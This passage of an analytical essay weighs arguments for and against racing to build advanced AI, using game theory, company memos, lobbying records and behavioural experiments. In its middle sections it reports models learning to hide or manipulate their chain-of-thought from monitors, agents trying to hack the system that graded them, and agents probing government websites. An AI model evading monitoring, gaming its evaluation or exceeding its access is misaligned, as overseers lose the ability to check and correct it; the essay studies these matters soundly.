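Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the race as a game between two players. They first assign payoffs as a supporter of racing would. They then lower the payoff when both sides race, because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone, because the winner may not gain decisive power.

| What happens | Your payoff, as supporters of racing see it | Your payoff, as revised by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
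|---|---|---|
| You race and your rival doesn't | 4 | 3 |
| Neither of you races | 3 | 3 |
| Both of you race | 2 | 1 |
| Your rival races and you don't | 0 | 0 |

Racing is better under the first set of payoffs whatever the rival does. Under the revised set, it gains nothing if the rival holds back but is still better if the rival races. The revision alone doesn't defeat the argument, because any fixed chance that the rival will race favors racing.

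The result changes if your choice affects the rival's. Let a be the chance that the rival races if you race, and b the chance that it races if you hold back. With the revised payoffs, racing is worth 3 − 2a and holding back is worth 3 − 3b, so holding back is better when:

b < 2a/3

If there is a 90% chance that China would race when America does, restraint is America's better choice only if it lowers that chance below 60%. Under the payoffs that supporters of racing prefer, the chance would have to fall below about 27%. The philosophers warn against putting weight on the exact numbers, but the calculation shows that the two sides need to argue about how much one country's restraint would change the other's behavior.

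Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think one country's restraint would substantially change its rival's behavior, since a country that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary. Arbel and Tokson similarly think that talk of a race can create the rivalry it describes. Supporters of racing can answer that restraint changes nothing if the rival can't see it or sees it as an opportunity. That is a good reason to want inspections and penalties for cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want both, though they concede that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement.

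They also consider threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. They think the threat might buy time, but it could escalate into war and wouldn't stop researchers from finding more efficient algorithms. They leave open the possibility that losing to a rival would be better than a race that could end in human extinction. That would overturn the table's results, because a country should then hold back even if its opponent is certain to race.

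"Holding back" can also mean anything from a total halt to filling in a form. Abiri objects to what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the view that every month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. However, much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, and it may not apply to a rule intended to cause delay, such as one that stops a training run for three months. For rules like that, it seems more honest to admit that they slow development and argue that the added safety is worth the delay.

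OpenAI applied the race argument to copyright. In March 2025, its head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025), sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan. In the passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy* (2025), the company predicted that Chinese developers would have unrestricted access to copyrighted data. It said "the race for AI is effectively over" if American companies have no right to train on such data under fair use, the exception in US law that allows some copying without permission.

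The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #11*, thought OpenAI's legal position was defensible but scorned this rhetoric. He favors compulsory licensing, as in radio, where broadcasters can play any song if they pay for it. OpenAI's argument doesn't rule this out, because a developer that needs the data to keep up with China doesn't necessarily need it for free. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books was 5% of the $30 billion it raised in one funding round in February 2026. Licenses for everything a model learns from could cost much more, and small developers might not be able to afford them, but OpenAI would have to show that the cost was ruinous.

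### Staying at the frontier

AI companies also use a version of the argument in which the worse actor is a less careful lab. They say a safety-minded developer has to build the most advanced models itself to have any influence over how others build them. Pachocki gives this reason for OpenAI's pursuit of computing power since 2017.

Another argument against slowing AI development is that safety research may depend on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that results from weak models may not hold for strong ones, so alignment researchers need strong ones to study. Advanced models may also be able to do some of the alignment research. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety work, which would remove much of the benefit of waiting.

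Critics of racing reply that speed reduces the time available for safety research. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research tests models for dangerous behavior, and learning that a model is dangerous is of little use if competition prevents the company from stopping.

A harsher criticism comes from *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It argues that safety-minded researchers sped up the AI race by rapidly scaling up OpenAI's GPT models, and that their safety reasons for doing so were flawed. The essay acknowledges that it is not a balanced analysis, and other companies might well have scaled up their models soon afterward. But the release of o1 shows that a leading lab can speed up its rivals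 just by proving that something works, so a company that counts its influence as a benefit of being at the frontier should also count this effect as a harm.

The influence is also worth having only if the company is willing, at some point, to use it in ways that weaken its own position, such as delaying a release or supporting a law that hurts its business. A company that always puts keeping its position first will never use its influence this way.

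### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025 Wired published an internal message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The message is unusually good evidence because he wrote it to explain the decision to colleagues at the time, not for publication. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Anthropic had turned down Saudi money the year before, citing national security.

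The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes Amodei as writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". His reason for giving it up was that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without this money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

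Amodei acknowledged that the investment would enrich dictators, which he called "a real downside". He meant to keep it purely financial, so that investors gained no leverage over the company. But he admitted that the prospect of money in future rounds could give them "some soft power", and he worried that the largest sums might come only with further concessions. Tangermann notes in *So Much for Ethical AI*, a hostile report, that Amodei still thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments key AI hardware and opposed building data centers in the region.

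Amodei blamed a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained by getting closer to Gulf governments. He would have preferred a rule that bound everyone, and without one he thought abstaining alone would put Anthropic at too great a disadvantage. This is a form of the race argument in which the competitors are other AI companies. His position is also in tension with his earlier essay, in which he wrote that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The two positions are consistent as long as the investors gain no control, so his admission about soft power matters more than the charge of hypocrisy.

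The published passages don't mention when AGI will arrive. They argue that staying at the frontier requires capital, but don't explain why staying there matters. The head of any company that needed a lot of money could have written them. A reader who already accepts the case for staying at the frontier can supply that reason, but the memo doesn't show whether Amodei would have kept the principle if he had expected AGI in 2050.

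Anthropic did later raise money from the Gulf. When Anthropic (2026) announced its $30 billion round, it named MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, as a co-lead and the Qatar Investment Authority as a significant investor. It also named more than thirty others and did not say how much each investor put in, so it is hard to judge how much harder staying at the frontier would have been without Gulf money.

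### Betting the climate on AI

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a case for setting limits aside that does not depend on competition with a rival. Asked in 2024 about the energy AI consumes, he said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because it is not organized to meet them, and added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it."

In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus objects that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies, and asks whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify the bet. The stake is a reason to check Schmidt's argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Aschenbrenner has a similar interest, since Anthropic listed his investment fund, Situational Awareness LP, among the investors in a later funding round.

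Schmidt's claim that the goals will be missed anyway is the weaker half of his argument, because climate damage increases with every additional ton of carbon dioxide, so missing a target by a smaller margin still reduces the harm. Elsayed-Ali (2025) points out that Google's emissions had already risen by 48% and Microsoft's by 29%, while both companies promoted AI as a tool for sustainability.

The bet is more reasonable if transformative AI is close. A few years of extra emissions from data centers might be worth accepting for technology that soon made clean energy very cheap. If the technology takes thirty years, or if the obstacle is political organization, as Schmidt suggests, the bet looks much worse. His argument therefore depends on imminence more clearly than the one in Amodei's memo does. Even if transformative AI is close, it doesn't follow that governments should leave AI's energy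 use unconstrained, since they could require new clean power to be built for new data centers.

### What the argument would permit

If all four premises of the race argument are true, a government would have good reason to speed up permits for power plants that could open in time, spend public money on computing, and restrict a rival's access to chips. It could also reasonably guarantee developers access to copyrighted work in return for payment. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China went further and recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

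The same premises would also justify stricter rules in some areas. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level 5 means they could keep out a determined and well-funded state. If the first country to have AGI gains decisive power, a developer that lets a rival steal its model has lost the race. Anyone who believes the argument should want compulsory security, even though it would be expensive and slow research down.

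Skipping tests of whether a model will stay under control is much harder to justify, because an uncontrolled AGI would benefit no one. The argument also does not support breaking rules that have little effect on speed, such as those on honest dealing with regulators or the treatment of contractors and departing staff. And it does little to justify American companies cutting corners to beat one another when the danger they cite is China.

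Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having but want governments to weigh its benefits against its risks, as they do with medicines and power plants. A supporter of racing could accept that procedure and expect the benefits of speed to outweigh the risks most of the time. But permission from a legislature would still differ from permission a company gives itself. A government that relaxes copyright law or planning rules has to do so in public, and voters can reverse it. A company that breaks the law because it believes the stakes require it relies on its own estimate of the danger, its opinion of its rivals and its confidence that it is the better actor, and it profits if all three favor breaking the law.

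## The case that the belief restrains, and the case that money explains the conduct

A developer who expects AI to become dangerous within a few years has a reason to be careful with it, since a catastrophe would kill the developer too. A company that sees its models as ordinary software doesn't have that reason, and would probably regard a three-month safety review as a waste of time. The restraint view is based on this difference. Defenders of the incentives view think the difference matters very little, because moving fast brings in customers and investors whatever a company's leaders expect of the future.

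### Why expecting danger might slow a company down

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $5 billion by skipping the last month of tests on a new model. If a disaster would wipe out the company, skipping the tests is a bad bet for its shareholders once it adds more than half a percentage point to the chance of disaster. A company that thinks its models can't cause a disaster sees no added risk and skips the tests. A company that believes transformative AI is imminent may think the added risk is much higher. But it may also think a month's lead is worth far more than $5 billion, so the belief makes a company more careful only if it raises the danger the company sees by more than the gain it expects.

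Pachocki thinks the danger should take priority. In *An Alien Mind* he calls for "extreme caution" and writes that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". His reasons are mostly technical. Developers can reward a model for behaving well in training, but they can't be sure it will behave well in situations unlike those it trained on. OpenAI's main check is to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, because a model trained to produce innocent-looking thoughts might learn to hide harmful ones.

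He reports that this check is getting less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He therefore expects limited confidence in monitoring to slow progress more and more, and says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

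Even in this essay, though, caution and commercial interest can favor the same decision. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the model's chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main reason was safety, since hiding the reasoning protected it from pressure to supervise it. He adds in a footnote that hiding it also kept competitors from training their own models on it. A company that cared only about competitors would have hidden it too.

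He says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders need strong models to secure critical computer systems before attackers use similar models to break in. But he doesn't want this argument to become an excuse for recklessness.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Six days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents had also tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

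Amodei thought that proposals for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He wrote that studying the models of that time to learn about the risks of later ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On this account, the case for restraint gets stronger as transformative AI gets closer, which is the opposite of what the loosening view predicts.

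His explanation is plausible, but the essay is weak evidence that the belief caused the change. The incident gave him a reason to worry about today's systems regardless of when he expected transformative AI to arrive. He was also writing four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, amid what *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) described as a surge of public and congressional outrage.

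The plan would require Anthropic to give up less than the essay's tone might suggest. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support because some coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead.

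Berkowitz reported that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya responded that Amodei was making a case to stop open source and concentrate power with Anthropic. Competitors who agree to slow down together also save money, which is one reason such agreements draw scrutiny under antitrust law. But Amodei's defenders can say that restraint lasts only if companies can afford it, and a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Sam Altman endorsed the call to slow down and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, which he had little reason to do if the plan mainly helped Anthropic.

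### Limits that a company sets for itself

A company that sets a danger threshold in its safety framework turns general caution into a specific promise. Managers make this promise before they know which product they will have to delay or how close the nearest competitor will be. People who expect strong temptation later have good reason to decide in advance.

The promise also costs more for a company that expects to have to keep it. If a delay would cost $2 billion, the expected cost of the promise is $1.6 billion for a company that sees an 80% chance of reaching the dangerous threshold, but $100 million for one that sees a 5% chance. The second company might accept that cost to look responsible. A framework is therefore weak evidence that a company takes the danger seriously, and its conduct after a model reaches the threshold is much better evidence.

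The obvious objection is that a company can rewrite its own promise. It will be most tempted to when a model reaches the threshold, because that model is probably also very valuable. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accuses Anthropic of changing commitments at the last minute when it finds it can't meet them. A company also controls much of the evidence about whether it has complied. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

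The best reply is that some of the people who make these promises want somebody else to enforce them. Pachocki suggests outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei was asking for government intervention in June, before the Hugging Face incident. After Amodei's September essay, Anthropic's policy chief called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked. Some voluntary practices have also become law. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting.

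A company may also keep its promises to protect its reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can encourage caution. But a company that cared only about hiring the best engineers would adopt the same practices, so this defense of voluntary limits depends partly on the incentives view being true.

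### Breaking rules without expecting a new world

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Its diesel cars carried software that detected the tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. The company wanted to sell cheap, powerful diesels that looked clean, and it did not need to believe the world was about to be transformed to cheat for that reason.

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* attributes the crashes to flaws in a flight control system that Boeing's management knew about and downplayed. Boeing was competing with a more fuel-efficient Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots in simulators. The page blames both scandals on pressure to bring high-performance products to market sooner and more cheaply than competitors. It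 adds that neither company is obviously less competitive for having cut corners, even after huge settlements.

Uber may be a closer comparison. It launched in many cities without the permits that local officials said it needed, and used a tool called Greyball to show some officials a fake version of its app to keep them from catching its drivers. Its managers thought whichever company first signed up enough drivers and passengers in a city would be hard to dislodge. AI companies may reason the same way about customers, chips and engineers, without having any view about superintelligence.

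In all three cases the benefit came early and any penalty came late. Volkswagen escaped detection for years. A company can discount a later penalty because it expects the world to be transformed first, but it can just as easily do so because it doesn't expect to get caught.

The comparison shows that organizations can break rules for speed and profit without believing that transformative AI is imminent, but the belief could still have an effect. Smoking causes lung cancer even though people who have never smoked also get it. These companies are also famous because they broke rules, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies under similar pressure follow the rules.

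Unlike carmakers, AI developers also say publicly that their product might kill everyone. Proponents of the incentives view need to explain why a company that wanted only profit would say so.

### AGI as a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. In its account, companies tell investors that AGI is close, and the investors keep paying for more data and computing power. This favors the few companies that already control those resources. Governments see a race that appears to have its own momentum, which gives them an excuse not to regulate the systems already in use.

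On this account, warnings of catastrophe also help sell AI, because they make the systems sound all-powerful and encourage governments to think they must stay ahead of China. The institute says the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It also points to a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits.

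Later progress in AI has weakened some of the institute's argument. The institute described the models of the time as shallow and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A year later, an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem. But an accurate forecast can still help a company raise money, so this progress does not refute the charge that AGI is a sales pitch.

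A harder problem for the institute is that a useful belief may also be sincere. If talk of AGI brings in billions, we should expect companies to talk about it whether or not their leaders believe what they say, so we can't tell from the money which leaders do. And investors wouldn't pay for the promise of AGI unless some of them believed it. So even in the institute's account, the belief has a large causal role. It might lead a company to take risks because its investors hold it, even if none of its executives do.

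### Warning in public, lobbying in private

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that tech companies have a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite, Axios reported. Bores co-wrote New York's frontier AI safety law and ran for Congress in 2026. A political group funded in part by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $7.6 million against him, according to *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026). Bores lost, although a group that received $20 million from Anthropic spent money supporting him.

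Altman's record fits the complaint fairly well. He asked the Senate to regulate AI in May 2023. In January 2025 he said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Gioino notes that in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". This change is the opposite of what we would expect if believing AGI is near makes people want more limits.

Massachusetts provides a better test because two companies that expect transformative AI soon took opposite sides on a bill there. In July 2026 the state senate voted to require independent reviews of leading models at least once every 120 days, to look for catastrophic risks that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the bill the country's "clearest and strongest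 AI legislation", while OpenAI opposed it. Google also sided against Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

OpenAI defended its position on safety grounds, saying the Massachusetts reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks that worried lawmakers. It preferred a uniform standard based on the Illinois law, which requires a yearly audit of whether companies follow their own safety guidelines. Its head of state policy compared the Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

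This resembles Pachocki's argument about defense, so it isn't necessarily a pretext, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. The findings in Massachusetts would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development. Less than three weeks after Ryan's report, Pachocki called for mandatory safety bars that a company would have to meet before continuing. OpenAI had opposed a rule much weaker than the one its chief scientist wanted. He may have lost an internal argument, or the company may prefer strict rules that don't exist yet to moderate ones that might pass.

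Anthropic's support may also have a commercial explanation, since frequent reviews may cost it less than they cost a competitor with less experience of outside evaluation. Still, the belief alone clearly didn't determine what the two companies did. The outcome was still undecided in early December. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House version of the bill lacked the requirement and that the two chambers had until January 5 to agree.

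### Acts that cost something

Defenders of the restraint view answer the charge of pretext by pointing to acts that are expensive to fake. A company that only wants to look responsible will accept a limit if

R > C

where R is what it gains from looking responsible and C is what the limit costs. An act is good evidence of sincerity only when C is larger.

Coxon's resignation probably passes this test, because he gave up his unvested shares. But a resignation shows only what one person believes, and it leaves the company with one fewer worried employee. If the most worried people keep leaving, a company may become less careful even though the belief restrained each of them.

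A halted training run is more relevant because the organization itself bears the loss. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest deployment models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources toward safety. OpenAI later paused training for the second time in three months after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

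The Hugging Face attack explains much of the August pause without any belief about AGI. But OpenAI had a second reason: tests suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities. Astra had not caused a scandal, so this looks more like restraint based on a forecast. It is hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up, though, because it released Astra early in September and had unusually strong reputational reasons to look careful after the attack. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The amounts and the internal reasons would be more persuasive than this general claim.

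### Where the views disagree

The table sets out what each of the three causal views predicts.

| Evidence | Loosening view | Restraint view | Incentives view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with similar finances but different expectations | Those that expect transformative AI sooner break more limits | Those that expect it sooner accept more limits | Little difference |
| Leaders' dates move earlier while money and competition stay the same | They become less careful | They become more careful | No change |
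| A safety limit becomes expensive | Leaders drop it and cite the stakes | Leaders keep it if it guards against catastrophe | Leaders drop it once it costs more than it earns |
| Ordinary rules, such as copyright | Believers are more relaxed about them than similar companies | No special care | Companies break them wherever it pays |
| Proposed laws against catastrophic risks | Believers resist laws that slow them down | Believers support them even at a competitive cost | Companies support them mainly when competitors would pay more |
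| Disputes between colleagues of similar rank | Those who expect AI soonest want to set limits aside | Those who expect it soonest defend limits | People side with their pay, shares and department |

These are tendencies, and one company may fit different columns on different questions. The row on ordinary rules can't refute the view that the belief restrains companies, because that view gives a company no reason to be unusually careful about its accounting.

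The incentives view is the easiest of the three to stretch to fit whatever a company does. Its defenders can say that a broken promise was expensive and that a kept one was good for business. To make the view testable, they need to estimate what a limit costs and earns before they know what the company did. The most telling cases would be expensive limits that a company could have dropped without outsiders noticing, because it can't gain a reputation for restraint that nobody sees.

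## Experiments and models on short horizons, haste and rivalry

Each causal view makes assumptions about how people or firms behave, and researchers have tested several of these assumptions in settings unrelated to AI. For instance, the loosening view loses one of its main mechanisms if people who expect an ending treat later payments just as everyone else does.

### Money after the end of the world

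Harold Camping, a Christian radio broadcaster, told his followers that the world would end on May 21, 2011. *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha et al., 2016) measured how sincerely the followers believed him by offering them a choice between a small payment at once and a larger one, up to $500, after May 21. Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ's return but had set no date for it, faced similar choices as a comparison group.

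The followers' choices suggested extreme and sincere belief, and raising the later payment barely changed them. Someone who takes $10 now over $500 a few weeks later is acting as if the later money has at most a 2% chance of being any use. Ordinary impatience doesn't explain this well, because the Adventists would have been impatient too.

This is good evidence that sincere belief in an imminent end can make later money nearly worthless to people, as the expected-penalty calculation assumes. Camping's followers would presumably not have worried much about a fine due on May 22. But the researchers only offered them prizes and gave them no chance to gain by doing wrong, so the study can't show whether they would also have cheated someone or broken a promise. The followers had an unusually good reason not to, because they expected God to judge them soon.

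The followers were also nearly certain, and they had an exact date. A developer who sees a 50% chance that money will lose its value within three years should still prefer $500 in three years to $200 today, unless very impatient. So the effect on an AI company is probably much smaller, even if everyone there is sincere.

### Games with and without a future

Economists study broken trust with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Pedro Dal Bó (2005) had 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, play it anonymously for money. In one version, each player earned 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 100 and the partner earned 10. Two hundred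 points were worth a dollar.

In half the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the same pair would play again. When the chance of another round was three in four, a game lasted four rounds on average. In the other sessions, some pairs knew they would play exactly four rounds. Both kinds of game had the same expected length, so any difference in behavior had to come from the known ending.

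The students cooperated 9% of the time when they met only once, and 38% of the time when there was a three in four chance of continuing. In the fourth round, 35% cooperated if the game might go on, compared with 11% if they knew it was the last round. Students anticipated the ending even in the first round, when 46% cooperated in the open-ended games and 35% in the four-round games.

Theory predicts roughly how likely another round has to be. Suppose both players cooperate until someone cheats, and then cheat forever. If d is the chance of another round, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when:

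65 / (1 − d) ≥ 100 + 35d / (1 − d)

This holds when d is at least 0.54. In a second version of the game, mutual cooperation paid 75 and mutual cheating 45, which lowers the threshold to 0.45. Dal Bó ran both versions with a 50% chance of continuing, which is below the first threshold and slightly above the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first version and 19% in the second.

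Later work supports the claim about the threshold. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) found that cooperation fell to low levels with experience when the chance of continuing was too low to sustain it. Each participant played between 23 and 77 repeated games. Earlier experiments had given mixed results, though in some of them people played against the experimenter rather than each other. Players can also keep cooperating despite a known ending if they can respond to each other almost instantly, since a player who cheats then gains very little before the other side retaliates.

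The threshold implies that even a strong belief in imminent transformative AI should do little damage to frequent dealings, such as those with a chip supplier, but more damage to a promise that the other side will check only once, years later. Suppose an executive thinks there is an even chance that AI will make existing business relationships meaningless within three years. If the company deals with a partner once a year, the chance that the relationship survives until the next deal is about 79%, well above the threshold in either game. If they deal once every three years, the chance is 50%, and cooperation is no longer worthwhile in the first game.

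The experiment differs from the AI case because both students knew when the game would end. A publisher that doesn't expect AGI may keep trusting an AI company that does, which makes cheating more tempting for the company. But the result isn't specific to AGI, since an executive about to retire also has a short horizon.

### Hurry

The best-known experiment on haste took place at Princeton Theological Seminary in December 1970. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students there to prepare a short talk and then walk to another building to record it. About half were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps an injured stranger after a priest has walked past. The rest were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates.

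An assistant told some students that they were late and had better hurry, others that the recording room was ready, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man working for the researchers, who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over him. Of the students told they had time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those told the room was ready and 10% of those told they were late.

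The experiment is famous but small. Forty students took part and 16 helped, and the percentages fit groups of eight, 22 and ten. The 10% is therefore one student, and if two more had stopped it would have been 30%. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of its size.

The study is even weaker evidence that thinking about ethics makes no difference, though people often cite it as proof. Of the students who were going to talk about the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 40 people could easily miss a real effect of that size.

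In interviews afterward, almost all the hurried students said that, on reflection, the man might have needed help. Darley and Batson suggest that some did not see the scene as an ethical decision while they were walking past. Others arrived looking anxious and had apparently decided not to stop. They were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, so they were torn between helping the experimenter and helping the man.

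Both reactions are plausible at an AI company. An engineer who thinks humanity depends on the right lab building transformative AI first would be hurrying for other people's sake. And if haste stops people from noticing that a rule applies, the company's emails and minutes won't contain a decision to break it, so searching them for people who cited the coming transformation would miss some of the belief's influence. Such a search would miss the influence of an ordinary product deadline in the same way.

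The seminarians were minutes late, however, and expecting AGI in three years doesn't by itself create such immediate time pressure. It does so only if managers respond by setting launch dates and shortening reviews, which managers at companies with no opinion about AGI also do.

### Moral credit in the laboratory

Psychologists call it moral licensing when people behave worse after doing something good. In a typical experiment, one group does something moral, or recalls having done so, while a control group does something neutral. Both groups then get a chance to be selfish, dishonest or prejudiced.

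*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) combined 91 such studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If that is right, a randomly chosen person from the licensed group would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing had no effect. But published studies tended to report larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers or journals had held back disappointing results.

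Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct the estimated effect for publication bias. One statistical method reduced it to 0.18, and another to −0.05, which means no licensing. They also noted that several large replications had found either no effect or a much smaller one than the original studies. The average effect is therefore between small and zero. Licensing seems stronger when other people can see what participants do.

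Good deeds can make people behave better, too, because people like to be consistent. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly (2024) summarizes experiments on when good deeds lead to licensing and when they lead to consistency, and warns that researchers don't understand this well. Licensing seems more likely after a good deed that was recent or required no sacrifice, while consistency seems more likely after one that required sacrifice. People also tend toward licensing when they think of a good deed as progress toward a goal, and toward consistency when they think of it as a commitment.

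If those patterns hold in companies, an AI developer that has just published an inexpensive statement of principles is at more risk than one that has delayed a profitable model. In most of these experiments, people also get credit for something they have already done, not for a mission they have yet to fulfill. I think moral credit is the weakest of the proposed mechanisms. Journalists' accounts of self-righteous AI companies may still be true, but they can't rely on a large, well-established psychological effect.

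### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum m, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so every precaution makes winning less likely. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

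A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have e = 1 and m = 1, and neither knows its own or the other's capability, each has a 50% chance of winning when both choose complete safety. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point. Winning rather than losing is worth 1, so the expected gain is about 0.01. The cut also adds one point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team wins, an expected loss of about 0.005. Both teams therefore have an incentive to cut safety.

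As both become less safe, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. They stop cutting at:

s = m / (e × n) = 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5

The result is a 50% chance of disaster, although both teams understand the danger perfectly and neither wants it. The table uses the model's formulas to show how this chance changes with the number of teams, their enmity and their knowledge, while m stays at 1.

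| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity generally make this race more dangerous, and it is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But at the lower level of enmity, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, because a leader that knows it is far ahead has no need to cut corners. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, the weak teams take the risks, and they are less likely to win against many rivals.

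The earlier model's result on knowledge depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied races in which a small lead improves a country's chances but does not guarantee a win. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. Learning about a rival can raise or lower the risk, because countries that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut corners. The earlier model is therefore not a general argument for secrecy between labs.

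### More firms, less safety

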